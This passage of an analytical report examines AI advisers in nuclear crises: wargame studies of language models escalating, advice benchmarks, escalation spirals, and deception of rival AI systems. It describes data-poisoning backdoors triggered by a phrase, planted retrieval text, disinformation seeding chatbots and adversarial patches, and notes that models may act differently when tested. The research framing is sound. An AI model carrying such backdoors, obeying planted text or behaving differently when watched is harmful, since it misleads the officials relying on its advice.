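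The list of options could also explain why the models chose nuclear weapons. Ten of Payne's 30 actions involve them, so a model that chose at random would pick a nuclear action a third of the time. But a random player would also have picked one of the eight concessions about 175 times over the tournament, and the models never picked any. A model also doesn't seem to need a list to choose nuclear weapons, since League and Dawson apparently let players describe their own moves in the third version as well.

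Sorting the games by these two features shows which combination is missing.

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players describe their own moves | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use |
| Players choose from a list | No game described here | Payne: nuclear use in at least 81% of games |

The comparison is rough because the games used different scenarios and rules. To separate the explanations, League and Dawson propose running all four combinations with one fixed version of one model in one scenario, for a few hundred runs in total. If nuclear use depends on the goal, however players make their moves, the goal is the main cause. If it depends on the list, whatever the goal, the list is the main cause. If nuclear use is common in all four combinations, the cause is probably the model or something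 else they share, such as the scenario.

With 300 runs, each combination would get 75, enough to tell a 20% rate of nuclear use from a 50% rate. The experiment would not show whether a tendency in the model came from the text it was trained on or from human feedback. To find out, researchers would need to run the game with the same model before and after its feedback training. They could also run one scenario with and without a deadline, which would answer a question that Payne's games left open.

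### From playing a leader to advising one

Even if researchers knew why models escalate in these games, they would not know how the same models behave as advisers. In the games, a model plays to win and its choices take effect at once, whereas an adviser may have to describe the situation, list options or explain risks to a leader who can ask questions or ignore the advice. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

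Payne's models were also playing characters. He described Beta's leader to them as unpredictable and dramatic, and Gemini was playing that leader when it made several of its remarks about using unpredictability as a tool. Payne points out that each model played both sides and kept its own style. But nobody would tell an AI adviser to be unpredictable and dramatic, so some of the boldest behaviour may have little bearing on advice.

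Presenting a decision as a game can change whether a language model will answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models, and several, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Some also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A refusal would be safer than a recommendation to launch, but it would not help a president who wants to know the arguments against launching.

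*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend what a named country should do in 76 nuclear crises. The models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order.

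The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. They recommended nuclear use or threats in 31% of answers for North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference need not be a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The figure of under 2% is a rate per answer, but Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one player would use a nuclear weapon in about 47% of games. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per decision. The two studies still differ, but the gap is smaller than the one between their headline figures.

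Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and pressure affected it much less when it was giving recommendations than when it was playing a leader. In Payne's games, its actions scored more than twice as high on average when there was a deadline as when play was open-ended. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options only 4.2 percentage points more often. The two kinds of pressure differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is a good reason not to predict a model's advice from how it acts when playing a leader.

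The models' inconsistency is more worrying in an adviser. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Staff could quickly ask the same question several times and report any disagreement, but agreement would not prove that the advice was sound. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

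Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their list of options had distorted the answers. When models were allowed to reject the whole list and propose something else, they did so in 12 of 64 answers to crisis questions. Across all the subjects in the benchmark, the models made 40 such proposals. Most combined listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one included a nuclear element. This suggests that lists keep models from proposing some useful diplomacy but are not the main reason they recommend nuclear threats.

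The benchmark is a multiple-choice test, and no human leader takes part in it. Jensen and colleagues did not have human experts answer the same questions, so it is unknown whether generals would have recommended fewer threats than the models or agreed with one another more often. They list human comparisons and longer exchanges between people and models as future work.

Wargames with people in the leading roles could fill part of that gap. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an experiment at George Mason in which an AI played Russia in a conflict with NATO in the Arctic, to test whether experts would find its behaviour realistic. A good imitation of an adversary could help a staff rehearse, but imitating an adversary is again a different job from advising. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) discusses experimental wargames as a way to study how decision-support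 AI might change a nuclear crisis. In such a game, officials would play the leaders, and the organisers could randomly assign each team advice from a model or from a human. People in the launch-warning experiment did receive advice, but the experimenter had set it beforehand. With a live model, researchers could see what it recommends to a worried official and whether the official follows the advice.

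## When rival states both rely on AI advisers

Most of the evidence so far concerns one government and its adviser. In a crisis between two major powers, both sides would probably have AI advisers, and each system would interpret moves that the other had helped bring about. Theorists worried about the human version of this problem long before AI advisers existed.

A government that does not want war may still strike if it believes its rival is about to. The rival, in turn, may be preparing to strike only because it fears the first government. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

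Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, explained how misreading can feed such fear. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) recounts his observation that leaders who expect hostility see it confirmed in ambiguous evidence, which they would read more kindly if it came from a friend. In Jervis's spiral, such leaders put their forces on alert to be safe, and the rival may take this as a threat and do the same, which seems to justify the first side's worry. Johnson adds that leaders tend to imagine an adversary as more disciplined and centralised than it is, so they are slow to suspect an accident. The models in Payne's games also treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

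Johnson thinks AI will make such spirals worse, mainly by speeding them up. He accepts that his argument is mostly deductive, because evidence about nuclear escalation is so scarce. A numerical example can at least show which assumptions matter.

### Three rounds of alerts

Suppose that, on some scale of damage, a state would suffer 60 if it struck first, 100 if its rival struck first, and 0 if neither attacked. If *p* is the chance that the rival will attack, the expected damage from waiting is 100*p*. The state therefore does better to strike first once *p* is above 60%.

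In a hypothetical crisis, two rival states each estimate a 10% chance that the other will attack, though neither plans to. Both happen to be holding exercises, and each side's AI adviser detects the other's forces going on alert. The advisers treat an alert as three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not, so each triples the odds of an attack from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. Both leaders raise their own alert level as a precaution. Each adviser counts this as a second enemy alert and triples the odds again, to 9:9, or 50%. After a third round the odds are 27:9, or 75%, and both leaders have reason to strike.

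The first update was reasonable, but in the second round each adviser mistakenly counted the rival's reaction as independent evidence of its plans. A ratio of three might mean that a state planning an attack goes on alert 90% of the time and a peaceful one 30% of the time. But a peaceful state that has just watched its rival go on alert might also respond 90% of the time, and then the second alert is no evidence of a planned attack. If the peaceful state would respond 75% of the time, the alert should multiply the odds of a planned attack by only 1.2.

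| Enemy alerts so far | Adviser counts each alert as new evidence | Later alerts multiply the odds by 1.2 | Later alerts count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| Three | 75% | 32% | 25% |

Human analysts can also mistake a frightened rival's defensive moves for aggression. An AI adviser would probably make this mistake more consistently, and its percentages would look carefully calculated. Developers could correct it by having the system estimate how a frightened but peaceful rival would behave. The system would need data on what its own side's forces had been doing, because intelligence about the enemy alone can't show that the enemy is reacting to them.

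A good AI adviser on only one side may not be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose one side's system correctly keeps its estimate that the rival is planning to attack at 25%, while the rival's system raises its own estimate to 75%. The calmer side now faces a rival that is about to strike out of fear, even if it didn't originally intend to. An estimate of 75% might now be right about the rival's next move, though it would have been wrong about its original plans. The calmer side's best chance is to stop raising its alert level before the rival reaches that point, so that the rival's adviser has no new measures to count as signs of an attack.

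Each side's forces also matter, because striking first gains much less if submarines are sure to survive. If the loss from striking first were 95 instead of 60, a leader would need to be 95% sure of an attack before striking, and even the faulty adviser would take five alerts to reach that level.

### How speed shortens the spiral

Each round lasts as long as a state needs to assess its rival's alert and then change its own. If human staffs take six hours to assess an alert and forces take two hours to respond, three rounds last 24 hours. If AI cuts the assessment to five minutes, three rounds last six and a quarter hours.

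Diplomacy may not speed up as much. Suppose the two leaders need 12 hours to reach each other and explain their exercises. In the slower crisis, they talk after the first round, when both estimates are at 25%. In the faster one, both estimates pass 60% almost six hours before the leaders talk.

A leader with fast software could still wait before responding, which would slow both sides down. But a leader who fears a surprise attack will worry that the rival isn't waiting. Johnson similarly argues that AI tools in general could give commanders more time to deliberate, but that they also speed up the fighting and so leave less time.

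### Similar models on both sides

Rival governments' AI advisers could make similar mistakes. Developers train language models on much of the same public text, and both governments can download the same open models.

Suppose each side's adviser has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless event for preparations to attack. If the errors are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one adviser errs and a 1% chance that both do. If the advisers always make the same errors, both chances are 10%. Using similar models therefore makes it less likely that either adviser errs, but up to ten times as likely that both do.

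Which is worse depends on how much danger a single error creates. Let *e* be each adviser's error rate and *q* the chance that both err. Let *a* be the chance of war if exactly one errs and *b* the chance if both do. The overall chance of war from these errors is then:

2*ea* + *q*(*b* − 2*a*)

Similarity raises *q*, the chance that both advisers err, so it increases the risk of war whenever a double error is more than twice as likely to cause war as a single one. For example, if each adviser errs 10% of the time, and war follows 5% of single errors and 30% of double ones, the chance of war is 1.2% with independent advisers and 3% with identical ones. If war follows 20% of single errors instead, the chance rises to 3.9% with independent advisers and stays at 3% with identical ones.

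Rival states that rely on similar AI models are more likely to get bad advice at the same time. This is dangerous when each side gradually raises its alert level in response to the other, because a calm side can often stop the escalation, and errors on both sides are probably much worse than an error on one. In a missile alarm, one side's mistake could be enough to start a war. Similar models might then be slightly safer, because their errors would coincide more often, leaving fewer occasions when either side is wrong.

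No public study seems to have measured how much the errors of rival states' military systems overlap. Two copies of the same model would receive different information, since each would monitor the other's country. They might still err together if both faced the same unusual event, such as a failure of navigation satellites, or shared a flaw, such as counting reactions as evidence. However, the three models in Payne's games behaved quite differently.

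If a state could run its rival's model, its planners could ask it before an exercise how their troop movements would look to the rival. They could also use it to work out how to deceive the rival.

### A crisis game about the rival's AI

In early 2023 CSIS ran a crisis game with 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend Orange State against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them identical briefings, except that only one group was told how far Purple had built AI into its military and government.

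CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes three rounds. In the first, players faced a crisis and chose three responses from a menu of 24, including diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. In the second, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. In the third, Purple launched widespread conventional strikes and hit Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites.

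Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' overall strategy, the average force of their first response or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. It did make a significant difference in the last round, when players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes. Players who didn't know about it used more force, though still without nuclear weapons, and argued that this would end the fighting.

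The same pattern may have appeared in the first round. About 36% of the informed group's choices were of medium intensity, compared with 60% of the uninformed group's, as players probed to find out what Purple could do. If every choice had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. But each player made three choices, and CSIS compared the groups in many ways, so the gap is only suggestive.

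In discussion, both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple, but worried that Purple's AI might mistake the extra aircraft and sensors for preparations to attack. They sent the aircraft and sensors anyway and relied on diplomats to explain. Later, some players feared that an attack on Purple's communications would cut its AI off from new information, so that Purple's leaders would get worse advice as the danger grew.

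CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it goes further than its game can support. Nobody in the game received advice from an AI, so it tested only what people believed about the other side's AI. CSIS had also scripted Purple's moves, so Purple would have escalated however calmly Green behaved, and no spiral of escalation could begin or end. The groups, of about 15 people each, were also too small to rule out large effects. If an unknown AI had doubled the share of players choosing a harsh response from 30% to 60%, a study of this size would probably have missed it.

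### Threats to launch automatically

In the spiral, leaders on both sides still decide whether to strike. A government might hand even that decision to software, because an automatic threat could be harder to dismiss as a bluff. Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can prevent a crash by swerving.

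The Soviet Union built a similar system, called "Dead Hand", that monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether fully automatic threats work. They asked Britons to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to respond with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds that way, and keeps the decision to launch for himself. In another, an AI will launch automatically. Participants also read a vaguer warning that made no explicit nuclear threat.

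In a survey of 800 members of the public, people who read about the automatic system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They also thought an accidental launch more likely. About 20% of the first group strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11% of the second. In another survey of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording, respondents again found the automatic threat more believable, but it had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy Putin.

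The third survey is the most relevant to leaders because it questioned 117 members of the British Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39% whether or not the threat was automatic. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automatic, a difference of ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with. The MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented threat.

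Automation may give a leader some bargaining power, although the evidence from politicians is modest and comes from a questionnaire. The scenario also made the threat easier to believe, because British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to prove.

In these surveys, only Russia had an automatic system. If two rivals both had one, they could end up like drivers in a game of chicken who both throw away their steering wheels and crash. In the example of the alerts, two systems programmed to launch above 60% would both launch after the third round, and no officer could ask whether the enemy was merely reacting.

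### How AI could steady a crisis

The best argument for using AI in a two-sided crisis is that it could help each government see that the other is afraid rather than aggressive. CSIS argues that pessimists overlook how better information reduces tension. A state that knows little about its rival's forces and resolve has more reason to assume the worst.

AI could look for expected signs of an attack that are missing, which anxious people tend to neglect. Suppose that a state planning an attack would leave its missile submarines in port only 30% of the time, while a peaceful one would do so 90% of the time. Seeing them in port should divide the odds of an attack by three, which cancels an alert that had tripled them. Two independent, equally strong signs would bring the 75% estimate back down to 25%. Human analysts could do this too, but software can check far more ports, railways and supply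 depots in an hour.

CSIS also points out that a system trained on past events would assign war a low probability, because troop movements are common and wars are rare. An adviser that started from one in a thousand instead of 10% would need seven alerts to pass 60%, even if it counted each one as new evidence. The lower starting estimate would delay the conclusion that war is likely, but the faulty reasoning would still lead there eventually.

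The same surveillance can make a crisis less stable if it finds the rival's weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz cite work on how AI might help track missile submarines and other nuclear forces that a state relies on to survive an attack. If better tracking cut the losses from striking first from 60 to 30, a leader would have reason to strike at 30%, and the faulty adviser would reach that level at the second alert. AI therefore helps most when it reveals what a rival intends without making the rival's forces easier to destroy. Governments can't easily get one ability without the other, since the same satellite images serve both purposes.

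In the CSIS game, the players who didn't know about Purple's AI thought both sides would be safer if each understood the other's systems. Governments are reluctant to tell a rival how their systems work, because the rival could use that information to find weaknesses.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, where they authorised a diplomatic effort that began in Switzerland in 2024. The Swiss talks went badly, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

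They did reach an understanding on nuclear weapons in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. That description is probably too broad, since the commitment Scharre and Depp welcome covers only human control of the weapons themselves.

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their published accounts side by side. The two are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

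Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 understanding to conventional war. But none of the written statements released after the talks mention the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese state agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

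Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the channel is working yet, or whether the round of talks due in November took place.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other. He and other experts mostly have in mind AI agents that break into foreign computer systems or shut down something like a hospital. An AI adviser that misreads an alert while working as designed would not count as this kind of incident, and its users might never notice the error.

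Leaders could still use the channel to explain an alert, but a state planning a surprise attack would also claim to be holding an exercise. If peaceful states send such a message 90% of the time and attackers 60%, it should cut an estimated 75% chance of attack to only 67%, which is still above the threshold for striking. If the message were sent one round earlier, when the estimate was 50%, it would cut it to 40%. A visible step, such as sending bombers back to their usual bases, is more convincing because it would hamper a real attack. If 60% of peaceful states but only 10% of attackers would take that step, it would cut the 75% estimate to 33%.

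Neither government can easily check whether the other keeps its promises about AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear treaties, which rely on physical measurements. Inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They have no comparable test for what software does inside a command post.

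The spiral could still happen with full compliance, since a person made every decision on both sides in the example of the alerts. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

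## Deceiving a rival state's AI assessment systems

A rival can mislead an AI adviser deliberately, or unintentionally when it is frightened. Armies deceived human analysts long before software existed. In one of the best-known cases, Egypt did so largely by repeating the same exercise.

### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

The Egyptian army held large spring and autumn manoeuvres from 1968 onwards. *From Maneuvers to War* (2018), a chapter on the Egyptian plan in a US Army book series, describes how the autumn 1973 exercise became cover for a real attack across the Suez Canal. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and sent many of them home on 4 October. Weeks earlier, convoys had carried bridging equipment to the canal, hidden some of it near the water and driven back west. On the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could still see Egyptian soldiers swimming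 and fishing.

Israeli intelligence saw most of this activity and knew the exercise's scenario. But its officers believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. They had seemed to be right that spring, when Israel raised its alert after reports of a coming attack but no war came, as the head of military intelligence had insisted.

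American analysts were also fooled. An internal assessment in Colby's *Post Mortem on Arab-Israeli Conflict* (1973) records that they saw Egypt's activity in late September as "essentially carbon copies" of earlier exercises and alerts. According to Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a later American review called the conclusion that there would be no attack "simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong. Israel had counted on 24 to 48 hours' warning and got about ten hours. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* recounts that even then, Israel expected the attack at six in the evening, four hours after it began.

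The same method could work on software that learns what is normal from past activity. Suppose a system counts vehicles near a border and raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the past 180 days. The count is usually about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so a build-up to 200 is ten standard deviations above average and sets off the alarm. If the rival then holds exercises with 200 vehicles on 30 of the next 180 days, the average rises to about 117 and the standard deviation to about 39. A build-up to 200 before a real attack would then be only about two standard deviations above average and would not set off the alarm.

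Cleaning the data would not fix this, because every count was accurate. Looking for things that an exercise can't explain would help more. On 4 October 1973, for example, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. By 5 October, five of the six senior Israeli military intelligence analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the official estimate didn't know that.

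### Decoys and disguises

In August 2023, during the war in Ukraine, satellite images showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that identify a target by matching it against images, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. The Defense Post quotes her as saying that many image-recognition models have trouble identifying a plane with tyres on it. Neither report says how often the trick works.

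A subtler disguise is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern calculated to make a model overlook an object. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patches against a model that finds cars in aerial images. In digital tests, strips placed around the car worked best, cutting the model's confidence by about 86% on average. When they tested printed patches outdoors, a patch of roughly a square metre on the car's roof worked better. They report a score ratio of 0.197 to 0.343, which presumably means that confidence fell to between a fifth and a third of its normal level. However, Woo and Lee had complete knowledge of the model, which a rival state would rarely have.

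Another recent test was less encouraging for deceivers. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals using only colours that their printer could produce. The printed decals had no detectable effect in the physical test, but the test was too small to show that they don't work. It could not rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted, or any other rate below 13.3%. An attack that failed in all of 21 independent attempts would leave about the same upper limit.

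In simulation, the decals fooled object detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a comparison object of the same size. Most of the apparent success came from having anything on the roof at all, so crude cover such as tyres might work about as well as a calculated pattern. Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier teams that also found physical attacks much harder than digital ones, and one that got patches to work on real cars.

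None of these tests used a military recognition system, and outsiders would struggle to build a realistic substitute. Liezenga and Nijskens (2026) note in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* that public datasets of military vehicles are scarce. They tried eight publicly available models on new pictures of military vehicles, some small or partly hidden, and concluded that a capable system still needs training on such images. A government's own classifier could therefore be easier or harder to fool than the models in published tests.

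### Corrupted training data

A deceiver can also tamper with a system's training data months or years before a crisis. The Texas National Security Review's *Introduction* notes that armed forces have an incentive to degrade the data their rivals' AI depends on, but it includes no measurements.

The best public measurements of data poisoning come from language models. In a 2025 study, Alexandra Souly and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on text that included some corrupted documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it.

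Military deception would require a subtler effect than this. Gibberish would alert any user, so a deceiver would want a model that answers normally except that it classifies one country's mobilisations as routine. Souly and colleagues did not test anything so subtle, and their models were much smaller than today's leading ones. The deceiver would also have to get the documents into the training data, and could not easily find out whether they had worked unless the rival used a public model. Holding real exercises is probably a more dependable way to corrupt the data, because the rival's own satellites would record them.

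### Planted text

Many AI systems search a collection of documents before answering and pass only the few most relevant ones to the language model. A false report that is selected therefore competes with only a few other documents, however large the collection is. In a 2024 study by Wei Zou and colleagues, adding five false texts per question to a database of millions made models give the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. The questions were factual, with short answers, and the attackers knew them in advance. An intelligence agency controls who can add reports to its own databases, but not what appears in the news and social media that its software may read.

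Planted text has already reached public chatbots. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues used different questions and found a rate of only 5%. They argued that chatbots turn to such sites mainly when there is little reliable reporting on a subject. If they are right, an AI adviser would be most vulnerable in the first hours of a crisis, before reliable reports appear.

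### Fake images and voices

During the Iran war, the state-aligned Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" satellite images that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that someone had used AI to alter a year-old Google Earth image of an American base in Bahrain. The fake was harder to dismiss because parts of the story were true. Two Iranian missiles had reportedly hit the base in Qatar, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*. The German broadcaster DW adds that Iran had also attacked the Bahrain base, and that genuine satellite images showed damage there.

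Other fakes from the war showed attacks in progress. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026) describes a video of a missile barrage on Israel, apparently filmed from a window beside an Israeli flag, which spread on Telegram channels linked to the Revolutionary Guards. The rooftops repeated a pattern across the neighbourhood. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports on a fake satellite image that appeared to show a strike on a decoy in Iran, the painted outline of an aircraft. The image's gibberish coordinates showed that it was fake.

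These fakes appeared in a real war, but they reached the public through social media, and there is no sign that they fooled an intelligence agency. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) raises the still hypothetical possibility that a government could secretly insert synthetic images into a rival's supply of satellite pictures.

In the summer of 2025, an unknown person used AI to imitate the voice of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and messaged at least five people, including three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated.

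### Hiding an attack, flooding the system and faking an attack

Egypt wanted to hide a real attack and needed the deception to work only until its troops had crossed the canal. A state that tries to hide an attack and fails usually loses only the advantage of surprise.

Flooding a system with doubtful material takes less effort, because it can work even if nobody believes the fakes. Suppose one genuine image of an attack arrives among 99 fakes, and detection software passes 95% of genuine images and 5% of fakes. Only about one in six of the images it passes will be genuine. A flood also gives people an excuse to dismiss real evidence, as Trump did when he suggested that pictures of the missile fragments in Minab might be AI-generated.

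Faking an attack is much more dangerous for the deceiver, because the rival may respond as if the attack were real. In the example of the alerts, three convincing fakes would be enough to make striking first look better than waiting. The deceiver would then suffer a first strike because of an attack it had never planned. A state might still fake a small incursion to see how its rival's air defences respond, or fake attacks repeatedly so that the rival learns to ignore the signs of a real one later.

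A third party doesn't face the same danger, because the retaliation would fall on the state it impersonated. The third party may want to get two rivals to weaken each other, or it may want to draw a powerful ally into a war. It has to make the evidence point to someone else, as in a false-flag cyberattack.

In November 2008, while militants from Pakistan were attacking Mumbai, a hoax call that involved no AI led Pakistan to put its air force on alert for about a day. The caller pretended to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistani press reports later named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant using a mobile phone from prison, though that identification is not certain. The episode shows that a hoax can reach a nuclear-armed state's leader when war already seems likely. A caller today could also use AI to clone the minister's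 voice.

### Does AI make deception easier or harder?

AI can make deception easier because many offices may use copies of the same model, so a trick that works on one works on all of them. If ten analysts each had an independent 30% chance of falling for a trick, the chance that it fooled all ten would be about one in 170,000. Real analysts are less independent than that, as the shared mistakes of 1973 show. But a deceiver who has a copy of the rival's model can secretly test tricks on it thousands of times, which nobody can do with human analysts.

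People may also be unable to spot the error. An officer who looks at a car with a patterned roof still sees a car, and has no reason to suspect that the software has missed it. An officer who sees only the software's list of detected vehicles may have no way to tell that one is missing.

AI can make deception harder because it can compare far more sources than a human staff can. A deceiver with a 70% chance of fooling each of five independent sources has about a 17% chance of fooling all five. Egypt would have had to make its convoys, radio messages and supply depots all look routine to software with detailed records of every previous exercise. Such software might have detected, for example, that some convoys returned lighter than they set out.

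The comparison works best for physical facts. An army is becoming harder to hide from so many sensors, but Egypt left its army in view and gave Israel a harmless explanation for what it was doing. More pictures of the same troops would have fitted that explanation too. AI therefore probably makes it harder to deceive a rival about where forces are than about what they intend to do.

There is little public evidence on how well such deception works. Governments don't publish how often deception misleads their assessment systems or which sources those systems rely on. The known fakes are also a biased sample, because they include only the ones that were detected.

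### Tracing a claim to its source

When there are only hours to respond, the most useful defence is to trace a claim back to the sensor or person that first produced it. Staff would ask what was recorded, when and by whom, and whether several reports come from the same original. In the Iran war, fact-checkers matched the Tehran Times's "before" picture to a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, in which every vehicle was in the same position. A reverse-image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, can take only minutes. PolitiFact used one to show that a supposed picture of the war was a Reuters photograph of a Hezbollah exercise in 2023.

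Checking for a watermark is also quick. In April 2026, Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* identified a fake partly from the invisible mark that Google's AI tools add to their pictures. But a government with its own image generator can leave the mark out. PolitiFact also warns that detection can lead to false accusations, and an analyst who wrongly rejects a genuine image could miss an attack.

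Other checks take longer. Getting a new satellite image may mean waiting for a satellite to pass over on a clear day. During the Iran war, companies restricted access to commercial satellite pictures, and critics cited by The Decoder argued that this helped fakes spread unchecked. Intelligence agencies also conceal the identities of their human sources, so an analyst may have to ask another agency to vouch for a report. In 2008, Condoleezza Rice, then the American secretary of state, had to speak to the real Mukherjee by telephone to establish that India wasn't about to attack, and she had trouble reaching him.

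No published study seems to measure how long it takes to trace reports to their sources in a crisis. As a rough estimate, if an assessment rests on 40 reports and each takes 20 minutes to trace, one analyst would need more than 13 hours and ten analysts would need 80 minutes. It would be faster to remove each report in turn, see which ones change the conclusion, and trace those first. If only three reports change it, three analysts could trace them in 20 minutes. Software can run this test in seconds if its designers have kept the original reports separate. The test could miss a group of planted reports that support one another, because removing any single one would change little.

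Tracing is little use in a missile alarm, when there is only time to compare the display with the direct sensor feeds. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that even in a slower crisis, the answer may come too late to calm a public outcry.

Tracing a report to a genuine source also doesn't prove that the explanation for what was seen is right. Israel could have traced every report of Egyptian troops in October 1973 to a real observation and still believed they were there for an exercise. Six hours of tracing would have used up more than half of the ten hours' warning it finally got. A government can call up reservists while its analysts check, and send them home if the alarm proves false. Israel had begun to do so that spring, but no attack came, and this strengthened the position of the intelligence chief who dismissed the warnings in October.

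## Attributing cyberattacks under time pressure

When a cyberattack takes down a power grid or health service, a leader usually knows what has stopped working long before anyone knows who is responsible. Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, has taken investigators from days to years. AI can speed up some of that work, but a leader in a crisis may want an answer within hours, and a language model will readily name a culprit.

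### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators start by comparing the malicious code with code from earlier attacks and checking whether the same servers, domain names or accounts have turned up before. They also compare the intruder's methods with those of known hacking groups, which the American research organisation MITRE catalogues publicly. Targets and timing add weaker hints. For example, Russian state involvement is more likely if the intruder keeps Moscow office hours and steals only Ukrainian army documents.

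An attacker can copy or fake almost all of this evidence. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) notes that fixed features such as file fingerprints and internet addresses often mislead investigators when attackers reuse tools or disguise their activities.

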